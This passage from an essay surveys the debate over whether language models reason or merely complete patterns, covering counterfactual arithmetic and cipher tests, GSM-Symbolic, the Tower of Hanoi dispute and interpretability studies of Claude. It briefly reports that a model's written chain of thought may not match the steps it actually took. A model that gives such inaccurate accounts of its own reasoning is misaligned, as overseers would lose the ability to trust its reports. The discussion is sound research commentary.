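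The argument also assumes that people can apply general rules to unfamiliar cases. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus draws on his research with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn the English past tense. They proposed that children learn irregular verbs such as "sing" and "sang" by similarity, and regular ones by a rule, "add -ed", which works on any verb. Pinker's example was "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev", whose verb nobody had heard before. Marcus applies the same idea to a self-driving car that hit an overturned double trailer. The computer scientist Phil Koopman explained that the system had not trained on pictures of overturned trailers, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus wants machines to have the general rule "don't run into big things", so that the trailer's orientation wouldn't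 matter.

In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (2023), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that models plan by approximate retrieval. They write something that looks like the plans in their training data, without working out whether each step is possible. In a valid plan, each action must be possible when its turn comes. Before a robot can put block A on block B, for instance, it must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it. Part of Kambhampati's evidence is that models did much worse when he and his colleagues renamed the objects and actions in planning problems. He proposed letting a model suggest plans while a separate program checks them.

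An agent has a weak version of such a checker, because the operating system returns an error when a command is impossible, and the agent can read that error. So a criticism of models that write whole plans at once doesn't automatically apply to agents. It still applies to mistakes that the system permits, such as deleting a file that a later step needs.

Evidence against one version of the argument may not refute the others. A model that solved every planning problem would refute Kambhampati's version but not Bender's, because by her account the model would still mean nothing by its words. Success on problems far from the training data would count against Marcus's version, but someone would have to show how far from the data those problems were. Descartes' version is the hardest to refute because he treats a single systematic gap in a machine's abilities as decisive.

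### What the sceptics held in 2026

In April, Marcus still wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that language models had "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization", though he found the coding agent Claude Code "genuinely impressive". He favours hybrids in which a neural network recognises patterns and a symbolic program plans. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. This objection is about who deserves the credit, whereas his 2023 complaint was that models never fully grasp multiplication.

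The phrase "stochastic parrot" has become a joke to some people. Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to add a note because people on social media were accusing him of demeaning the models.

*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay by John Pavlus in Quanta Magazine, describes Kambhampati's recent argument that the intermediate text in a chain of thought need not make sense to be useful. The text could include fake exclamations such as "aha" or, under the right conditions, consist of dots. Kambhampati says that whether it is a faithful reasoning process is "beside the point". But the model could be computing something useful while it writes the dots, so the argument does not show that the model only completes patterns.

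In the same essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that how much the inner process matters depends on the case, and brings up AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures. Biologists can check a predicted structure by experiment, so they can use it without settling whether AlphaFold reasons. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone overnight may have no such check, which would give them more reason to care how it reaches its decisions.

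Chollet's position is narrower than Marcus's. In the 2026 report on the ARC Prize, he and his colleagues held that models' reasoning was still limited by how much relevant knowledge their training covered, and that people's reasoning is not limited in this way. Alberto's July 2026 newsletter post, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, credits Chollet with the phrase "fluid, not crystallized" for the intelligence his tests require, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently rather than use skills already acquired. Alberto took GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games as a sign that models still struggle outside their training distribution. Newer models overtook that score within months. A commenter on the post had already argued that even a perfect score would prove nothing, because developers could reach it by training on similar games. That may be true of a particular test, but applying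 the objection to every possible test makes the limit premise impossible to refute.

### What the training objective leaves open

A training objective specifies what a system should output, but not how it should arrive at the output. In pre-training, the objective is to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(next token | text so far)]

Here p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the token that came next, and E is an average over the training text. L depends only on these probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same L, even if one looks up its answers and the other works them out.

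Suppose the text so far is "47 + 38 =". There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and a large model could memorise them all. For eight-digit numbers there are (9 × 10^7)^2, or about 8 × 10^15. That is hundreds of times the number of tokens in very large training sets, which have tens of trillions, and thousands of times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so the model could not store a table of all the answers. Adding column by column requires only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. So a model that predicts long sums well must have some method that works on sums it has never seen, and training favours such a method because it lowers the loss L.

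This shows that the training premise is ambiguous. Correct addition is a regularity of text that contains correct sums. If "statistical regularities" includes this kind, the premise is true but no longer implies that models lack rules. If the term means only that some words tend to occur near others, the training objective does not make the premise true. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that the linguist Tom McCoy compares the symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, whose dots look like nothing much up close but form patterns from further away. In that comparison, describing a model as a next-token predictor is like describing the dots and leaves out any larger structure.

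Evolution offers an analogy. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet it produced eyes, and brains that can learn arithmetic, because these helped. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. But the analogy is imperfect, because animals evolved in contact with predators and falling rocks, while a model in pre-training encounters only descriptions of them. Bender and Koller could therefore accept everything said about addition and still doubt that a model knows what a bear is.

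Marcus answers that models could have learned such methods but have not. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he grants that language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but says that approximating a function differs from learning it. An essay in the same magazine contrasts a system that knows how addition works, and so can evaluate any expression, with one that trained on examples and will always fail outside them.

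Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, discusses MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million records of arithmetic. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT at the time, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. Marcus took these results as proof that the model was generalising from similar examples and had never learned the multiplication algorithm, since a calculator would have scored 100% throughout.

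The case shows that a model can train on a huge amount of relevant data without learning a complete rule. But simple recall cannot explain the 85%. There are about four billion different products of two five-digit numbers, counting a × b and b × a as one. Each MathGLM record contained at most nine operations, so the whole dataset could have covered little more than a tenth of them. The model had learned something that worked on most products it had never seen and became less reliable on longer ones, as a person multiplying in their head might. Researchers would have to examine a model's circuits to learn how it adds internally, because they cannot tell from its scores.

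Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The training now makes a different quantity large:

J(θ) = E[R(output)]

Here the average is over the model's own outputs, and R is the reward. Suppose that 2% of web pages containing "47 + 38 =" continue with 75, because someone forgot to carry. A model that predicted those pages perfectly would give 75 a probability of 2%. If the model is instead rewarded for correct answers, the best probability for 75 is zero, however many people make that mistake. The model also trains on the consequences of its own errors, which don't appear in any existing text.

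Sceptics have two answers to this. The first is that practice on more kinds of task widens the training distribution without getting the model beyond it, so reinforcement learning weakens the training premise but not the limit premise. The second is that rewarding the final answer does not reward sound steps. In NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a professor there who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current methods give models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought: "I would say the chances are not very high." He is questioning whether the written steps match what the model did, not claiming that the model fails to reason.

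### No learner copes with every kind of novelty

The limit premise is similar to an argument David Hume made in the eighteenth century. He argued that every inference from past cases to new ones assumes that the new cases will resemble the old, and that experience cannot justify this assumption without taking it for granted. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1996, give a mathematical version of this point.

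One of Marcus's experiments from 1998 shows how they work. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. When he then gave them odd numbers, they got the last digit wrong. With four-digit binary numbers there are 16 possible inputs, of which 8 are even. If a learner has seen only those 8, each of the 8 odd numbers could in principle go with any of 16 outputs, so 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, different functions fit the training data perfectly. Averaged over all of them, any prediction about an odd number is right one time in 16. In general, if Y is the set of possible outputs, every learner has the same average error on inputs it has not seen:

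average error = 1 − 1/|Y|

People shown the same examples would say the rule is to copy the number. "Copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the examples equally well. People prefer the first rule because of assumptions they held before seeing the examples, and they would be wrong if the second rule were correct.

So no learner, human or machine, can cope with arbitrary novelty, and the premise about humans cannot literally mean that people handle situations unlike anything in their experience. The driver who avoids the overturned trailer has never seen one lying at that angle, but has spent a lifetime among solid objects and descends from animals that also lived among them. The two sides disagree about which regularities people and models learn.

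The sceptics can accept this and keep most of their position. The theorem averages over every possible function, and almost none of those functions describes anything in the world. In the real world, copying is common and big objects stay solid when they tip over, so a learner that readily forms rules of that kind will do better than one that doesn't. Marcus has said for decades that neural networks lack a good way to acquire such abstractions. But that is a claim about particular learners, and further training or a different design could make it false. It doesn't follow from the fact that models learn statistical regularities from data, because people also learn from a limited sample of the world. Marcus's networks had a single hidden layer, and the theorem is no reason to assume that a far larger network of a different design would prefer the same wrong rule.

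### From a failure to its cause

Many sceptics put less weight on how training works than on what happens in tests. A model fails at something easy, so it must have been completing a pattern. That inference needs a further assumption, that a reasoner would not have failed there. In terms of probability, a failure supports pattern completion over reasoning to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

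P(failure | pattern completion) / P(failure | reasoning)

If a pattern completer would fail a test 90% of the time and a reasoner 5%, failure is 18 times as likely for the pattern completer, so it is strong evidence that an agent only completes patterns. If the test is so long or awkward that a reasoner would fail 60% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.5 and a failure is only weak evidence. Descartes avoided this problem by defining reason as a universal instrument, which makes a reasoner's chance of failing close to zero.

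The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how much depends on that number. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models solved small versions and broke down on larger ones, a result that Quanta Magazine cites as a prominent and credible critique. But someone who knows the method perfectly and makes an unnoticed slip once in a thousand moves would also score far worse on larger versions. They would finish four discs without a mistake 98.5% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and fifteen discs practically never.

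Marcus addresses this in a parenthesis, saying that people who master the puzzle develop more robust solutions. The argument needs this assumption, which may well be true, but he offers no data for it there. He then describes an experiment at Tufts University with models that control robots. The best model solved the three-block puzzle 34% of the time, and neither of the two tested could solve a four-block version. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block puzzle 95% of the time and the four-block version 78% of the time. Three blocks take seven moves and four take fifteen. If every move had the same chance of success, a 34% success rate over seven moves would fall to about 10% over fifteen. Unreliable moves would therefore explain most of the drop to zero, whether or not the model grasped the rule. The hybrid's advantage is still large, and it should matter to someone buying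 a robot.

Short problems avoid the difficulty because they give a reasoner few chances to slip. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University published an example in 2025. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes how a model contradicted itself over whether the United States was founded in a leap year. A careful reasoner would be unlikely to do that, so the failure is reasonable evidence about that model. But the reporter put the question to GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both solved it. They are also language models, so being a language model cannot by itself explain the mistake. The question may have been in the newer models' training data, which would need checking.

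The same researchers also trained a small model, and its accuracy fell when a problem needed slightly more steps than its training examples had. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, objects to drawing broad conclusions about reasoning models from a toy model, partly because he thinks reasoning probably requires language.

The log files from the command-line tests raise the same problem. To find out whether an agent's report of zero matching lines is a sign of pattern completion, someone would have to give people only the search command and its output, without a text editor, and count how many also reported zero.

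## Tests that alter familiar problems

Few researchers run a control group like that. Most take a kind of problem that a model solves well, change the wording or one rule while keeping the method of solution, and measure how far the model's score falls. A model that follows the rules should do about as well on the altered problem, while one that relies on familiar examples should do worse. The method is therefore a natural test of the limit premise, that success depends on resemblance to the training data. The best-known studies date from 2023 to 2025, and some of their results no longer hold for newer models.

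A fall in score shows that something other than the method of solution affects the model. It doesn't show that the model lacks the rule, because a model can know a rule and apply it unreliably. Nor does it show that people would do better, which is what the failure premise needs. For that, someone would have to give people both versions and compare the two falls:

excess fall = (model's familiar score − model's altered score) − (people's familiar score − people's altered score)

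Suppose a model's score drops from 98% to 39% when a problem is altered, and people's scores drop from 98% to 70% under the same conditions. The altered problem is then harder for people too, and only 31 points of the model's 59-point drop need an explanation specific to models.

### Base nine and swapped chess pieces

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built altered versions of eleven tasks, which they called counterfactual tasks, and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. One task was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base nine, 37 + 25 makes 63, because 7 + 5 is one group of nine with three left over. Sums like this test whether a pupil understands carrying or knows only the routine.

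When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. To check that it had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after another in base nine, and it was right 90% of the time. So misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop. GPT-4 also did better in bases eight (60%) and sixteen (74%), which programmers use, than in bases nine (39%) and eleven (57%), which hardly anyone uses, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern well either.

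In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. Wu and colleagues then swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. Opening with a knight to f3, for instance, becomes illegal because no knight can reach f3 from its new square. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though it made no mistakes when asked where the swapped pieces stood. This is stronger evidence than the base-nine sums because GPT-4 had the relevant facts but could barely use them to judge legality.

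GPT-4 added more accurately in bases eight and nine when the prompt included worked examples. One example raised its score in base eight from 60% to 97%. A single example could hardly teach a system to add in base eight, so GPT-4 must have had most of the ability already. In base nine, even sixteen examples raised its score only to 88%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

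They also suggested that people can adapt to such changes given enough time, but didn't test this on anyone. Their models date from early 2023, so the scores are out of date. The best later evidence on rare versions of common tasks comes from experiments on ciphers and word puzzles.

### Ciphers that are common or rare in text

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv". The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, but some shifts are more common online than others. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it.

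In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from how models are trained that these frequencies would matter. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least half with a shift of 13, the three common shifts. It decoded under 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three by counting letters could also decode a shift of two.

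Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 formed a word from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, and from the second letters 3% of the time. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%. It sorted numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and into descending order with 80%, and these two orders appear about equally often in web text. The similar scores for numbers make it unlikely that GPT-4 did worse on reverse alphabetical order simply because sorting backwards is harder.

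The probability of the answer also made a difference. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that hid ordinary sentences, but 13% of those that hid improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output in terms of how well it fits the input and how likely it was beforehand:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

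Suppose the coded message fits the correct, unusual sentence 100 times better than it fits a wrong but ordinary one, and the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in English. The wrong sentence is then ten times as probable. If the decoder had mastered the cipher, the wrong sentence would not fit at all, and how common it is wouldn't matter. Favoring common sentences is therefore sensible for a system that is unsure what the message says, much as a listener on a bad telephone line fills in what the caller probably said. This doesn't explain why GPT-4 was unsure, since the cipher allows only one correct decoding.

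GPT-4's errors are better evidence of pattern completion than its score alone. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted twelve places, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Someone who miscounted letters would have produced gibberish, so the fluent reply suggests that GPT-4 was guessing at a likely sentence.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It formed words from the second letters of other words with 99.9% accuracy, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. On ordinary sentences it did roughly as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13, although the shift of 12 is over 100 times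 rarer online. The claim that models fail at rare versions of simple tasks has therefore been out of date since 2024, at least for these tasks.

Some dependence on frequency remained. o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", the model again did worse at reverse order than at alphabetical order. It also wrote far more reasoning tokens for second-letter words than for first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. Reinforcement learning had weakened the effects of text prediction without removing them. That counts against the strong form of the training premise, that a model has only the statistical regularities of text, and in favour of a weaker form, that those regularities still affect it.

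### School arithmetic with irrelevant details

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that developers long used to measure progress. Because it is popular and fixed, its problems may have leaked into training data. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. In some versions they added clauses that required more steps, and in others a clause that didn't affect the answer.

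| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasised the second column, because a pupil who understands a problem should do equally well whether it is about 44 kiwis or 52. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The smaller models lost several points, though whether those losses are more than chance is open to dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of them statistically significant, but accept that they are not significant under the assumptions of Desi Ivanova and colleagues, who criticised the analysis.

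They also found it telling that a model's score varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. For Gemma2-9b, the gap between the best and worst of the 50 sets was more than 12 points. Some variation is unavoidable with sets this small. If a pupil got each problem right with a probability of 79.1%, the standard deviation of the scores would be

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 4.1 percentage points

The spread of Gemma's scores was about 3.0, no more than that of a pupil who understands the method but makes careless mistakes on about a fifth of the problems, so the spread gives no information beyond the average.

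The models differ more on the longer problems. One template gives a per-minute price for a telephone call, then adds a lower rate after 25 minutes, then a discount on large bills. Adding two such clauses cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini and Gemma by about half. o1-preview lost none, so even in 2024 the conclusion that added steps break a model's reasoning did not hold for the best reasoning model.

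The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, a shopper buys school supplies at today's prices, but prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help, although a few weaker models improved considerably.

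These mistakes look like pattern completion, since in most school problems every number has a use and a phrase like "five of them were smaller" often signals a subtraction. But pupils learn the same habit from such problems. Some of the clauses are also ambiguous. One problem is about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and a reader could reasonably assume that the donation matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave none of the problems to pupils, so their results don't show how much of the fall is specific to models.

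The newest model in the study came out in September 2024, so its 77% is no guide to how models perform in 2026. Newer models are better at difficult mathematics, but the kiwi problem was never hard, and a model could be very good at difficult mathematics and still be too ready to use every number it is given.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of adjustable size, with 25 attempts at each size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the largest. Just below the size at which their scores fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write shorter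 chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The Tower of Hanoi grows quickly. To free the largest of n discs, the player has to move the n − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the other n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, and the models had to list every move as three numbers in brackets. If each move takes about ten tokens, the full list needs some 330,000 tokens. The limit was 64,000, so no model could have given a complete answer, however well it reasoned. The models were also prompted to include complete lists of moves while thinking, so even twelve discs, with 4,095 moves written out twice, could have exceeded the limit.

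*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made this objection and tried a different test. In its preliminary experiments, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had to write a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data. Their answer is reasonable, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for teaching recursion and a model could recite the program from memory. The test shows that the models had the method in some form, but not whether they could have worked it out themselves.

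In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve discs and argued that output limits can't explain the failures on the rest. The models started to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. At eight discs the first wrong move came around move 40, long before any output limit, so output length doesn't explain why the models start to fail at these sizes.

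DeepSeek-R1's apparent collapse on the Tower of Hanoi could be the result of ordinary slips. The model solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts and failed at nine. Eight discs take 255 moves, so that success rate corresponds to one error in about 150 moves. At the same error rate, it would solve nine discs 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts on average. The apparent collapse is therefore about what a constant error rate would produce. R1 still failed at eight discs when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a system can make mistakes without choosing at random.

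Occasional slips explain other results less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 without a mistake with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. In a puzzle where red and blue checkers swap sides, models failed at a size that takes only 24 moves. One error in 150 moves would spoil only about 15% of 24-move solutions, so failures on these short puzzles are better evidence of a real weakness than the paper's better-known Tower of Hanoi results. Giving models the algorithm didn't help with either puzzle.

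The river-crossing puzzle was the weakest part of the original study. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues left those cases out of the revised version. There they stress that models mostly failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes eleven moves, and that Claude made its first mistake after about four moves. They suspect that this puzzle is rarer on the web than the Tower of Hanoi, which would support the limit premise. The critics explain the failures differently, though both explanations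 could be true. They say the river puzzle requires a search through possible moves, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, partly supported both sides. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still had trouble at around eight discs, so output limits did not fully explain the failures. However, it solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had a solution. Those large puzzles may be easier than they sound, because repeating one routine gets any number of pairs across in a boat that holds four.

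*BeyondBench* (2025), a later test that includes the Tower of Hanoi, reports a failure by Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a chain of thought. Given seven discs, the model made 22 correct moves, put disc 5 on top of disc 3, made 40 more invalid moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished. The six-disc puzzle takes 63 moves to solve. A person might lose track in the same way, but would probably notice that the discs were in the wrong place. The example is little evidence about the strongest models of 2025, and even less about those of 2026. For an agent that can run code, the original result had already lost most of its practical importance by mid-2025, since the agent can write a short program that lists the moves.

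Shojaee and colleagues did not test people. Someone asked to dictate the 1,023 moves for a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without a board or pencil would very likely fail too, so a comparison would have to specify which aids people and models may use.

### Small models trained on letters

In all these studies, "familiar" is a guess based on what is common online, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided guessing in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models from scratch on an artificial language that they controlled completely. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters.

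The language consists of short strings of letters and two operations. The first, f₁, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The second, f₂, moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the string after the first operation serves as the chain of thought.

On combinations from their training, the models answered every problem correctly. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on f₁ twice, f₁ then f₂, and f₂ then f₁, and asked for f₂ twice. The models had seen both operations in both positions, but they got only 0.01% of the problems right. They carried out the first step correctly every time and almost always got the second one wrong. Models trained only on f₁ then f₂, and asked for the reverse order, gave the right answer every time but got the intermediate step wrong. They had used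 the order they knew, which doesn't affect the result, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. This is clear evidence that a correct answer can follow a chain of thought that doesn't match the problem.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

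The description is fair for these models, but their training data did little to favor learning anything better. Whenever f₂ came first in training, f₁ came second, so a model that learned "after f₂, do f₁" would have made no errors. Marcus's networks were similarly trained only on even numbers and learned to end every number in 0. When Zhao and colleagues added the missing combination to further training, the models learned it quickly from as little as 0.015% of the data. A frontier model is trained on millions of instructions in different combinations, and learning a separate rule for each would work badly.

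The paper also offers a theorem. It measures the distance Δ between training and test data on a scale from 0, where they are identical, to 1, where they have nothing in common. If no single error can cost more than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. This puts a ceiling on the error. When Δ is small, a model that did well in training must also do well on the test. When Δ is large, the ceiling rises above B, the worst error possible, and the theorem allows anything from complete failure to perfect success. For models trained on four-letter strings and tested on five-letter ones, Δ is 1. The theorem would hold just as well if they had scored 100%. It therefore gives no support to the limit premise, which says that a model must fail far from its training data.

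Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same artificial data to see whether the result held for larger models, and found similar trends. This shows that narrow training can give a larger model narrow habits too. Fine-tuning a model on this data differs from explaining the two operations to it in plain words and asking it to apply the second one twice, which is closer to how people use frontier models. o1-preview's success with the shift of 12 suggests that a reasoning model can do at least some tasks of this kind. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure Δ for commercial models.

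## What is found inside the models

Researchers can test whether learning to predict text teaches a model only statistical regularities, even without knowing what the model trained on. If it does, nothing inside the trained model should work like a rule. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace the internal steps a model takes to get from a question to an answer.

### Finding a representation and changing it

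A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and revises the vector in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each vector separately with thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

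The easiest thing to do with these vectors is to read them, by collecting them for many prompts and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with Meta's Llama3-8B and prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their probe could predict the answer from the equals sign's vector, but only from about the middle layer onwards.

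A successful probe shows that a vector contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can recognise a smoker by his yellow fingers, although they don't cause him to smoke. Probes may also be able to recover several descriptions of the same situation from a model's vectors without showing which one the model relies on, as *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

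So researchers also change the representation and check whether the output changes as predicted. Nikankin and colleagues ran "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and replaced the output of one component with what the same component had produced for "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They then calculated

effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. If the swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 90% to 60%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. If the effect is zero, there is no evidence that the model relies on that component, whatever a probe can read in it.

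### Two steps to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, the team trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, with 30 million "features" that often stand for one concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, the substitute yields a diagram of which features promoted which. The diagram is a hypothesis about the real model, which the team tested by altering that model.

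Claude completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The diagram suggested that it did this in two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A model could also reach this answer by association, because texts about Dallas often mention Austin. But when the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

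In the more demanding substitution test, the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, while the prompt still said Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", which an association between Dallas and Austin can't explain. The second step seems to have found the capital of whichever state the features represented, although some replacements that weren't US states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer. The diagram also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both a shortcut and a two-step inference contributed to the original answer, "Austin".

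In another experiment, the team changed the operation Claude was performing. Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the team replaced its features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. The team also found signs of planning in rhymed couplets. Before writing the second line, Claude often activated features for the word that would end it. When the team inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. So a model that writes one token at a time can still choose its words to fit one that comes much later.

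Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because their method worked on them. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. The cases are good evidence that a language model can take an internal step that works like a rule, but they don't show how often this happens.

### How models add

Claude worked out 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which makes about 92. The other found the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

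The last digit came from a memorised table, but the table has some of the generality of a rule, because the model also used it in text that looks nothing like a sum. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model worked out the year of publication as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998.

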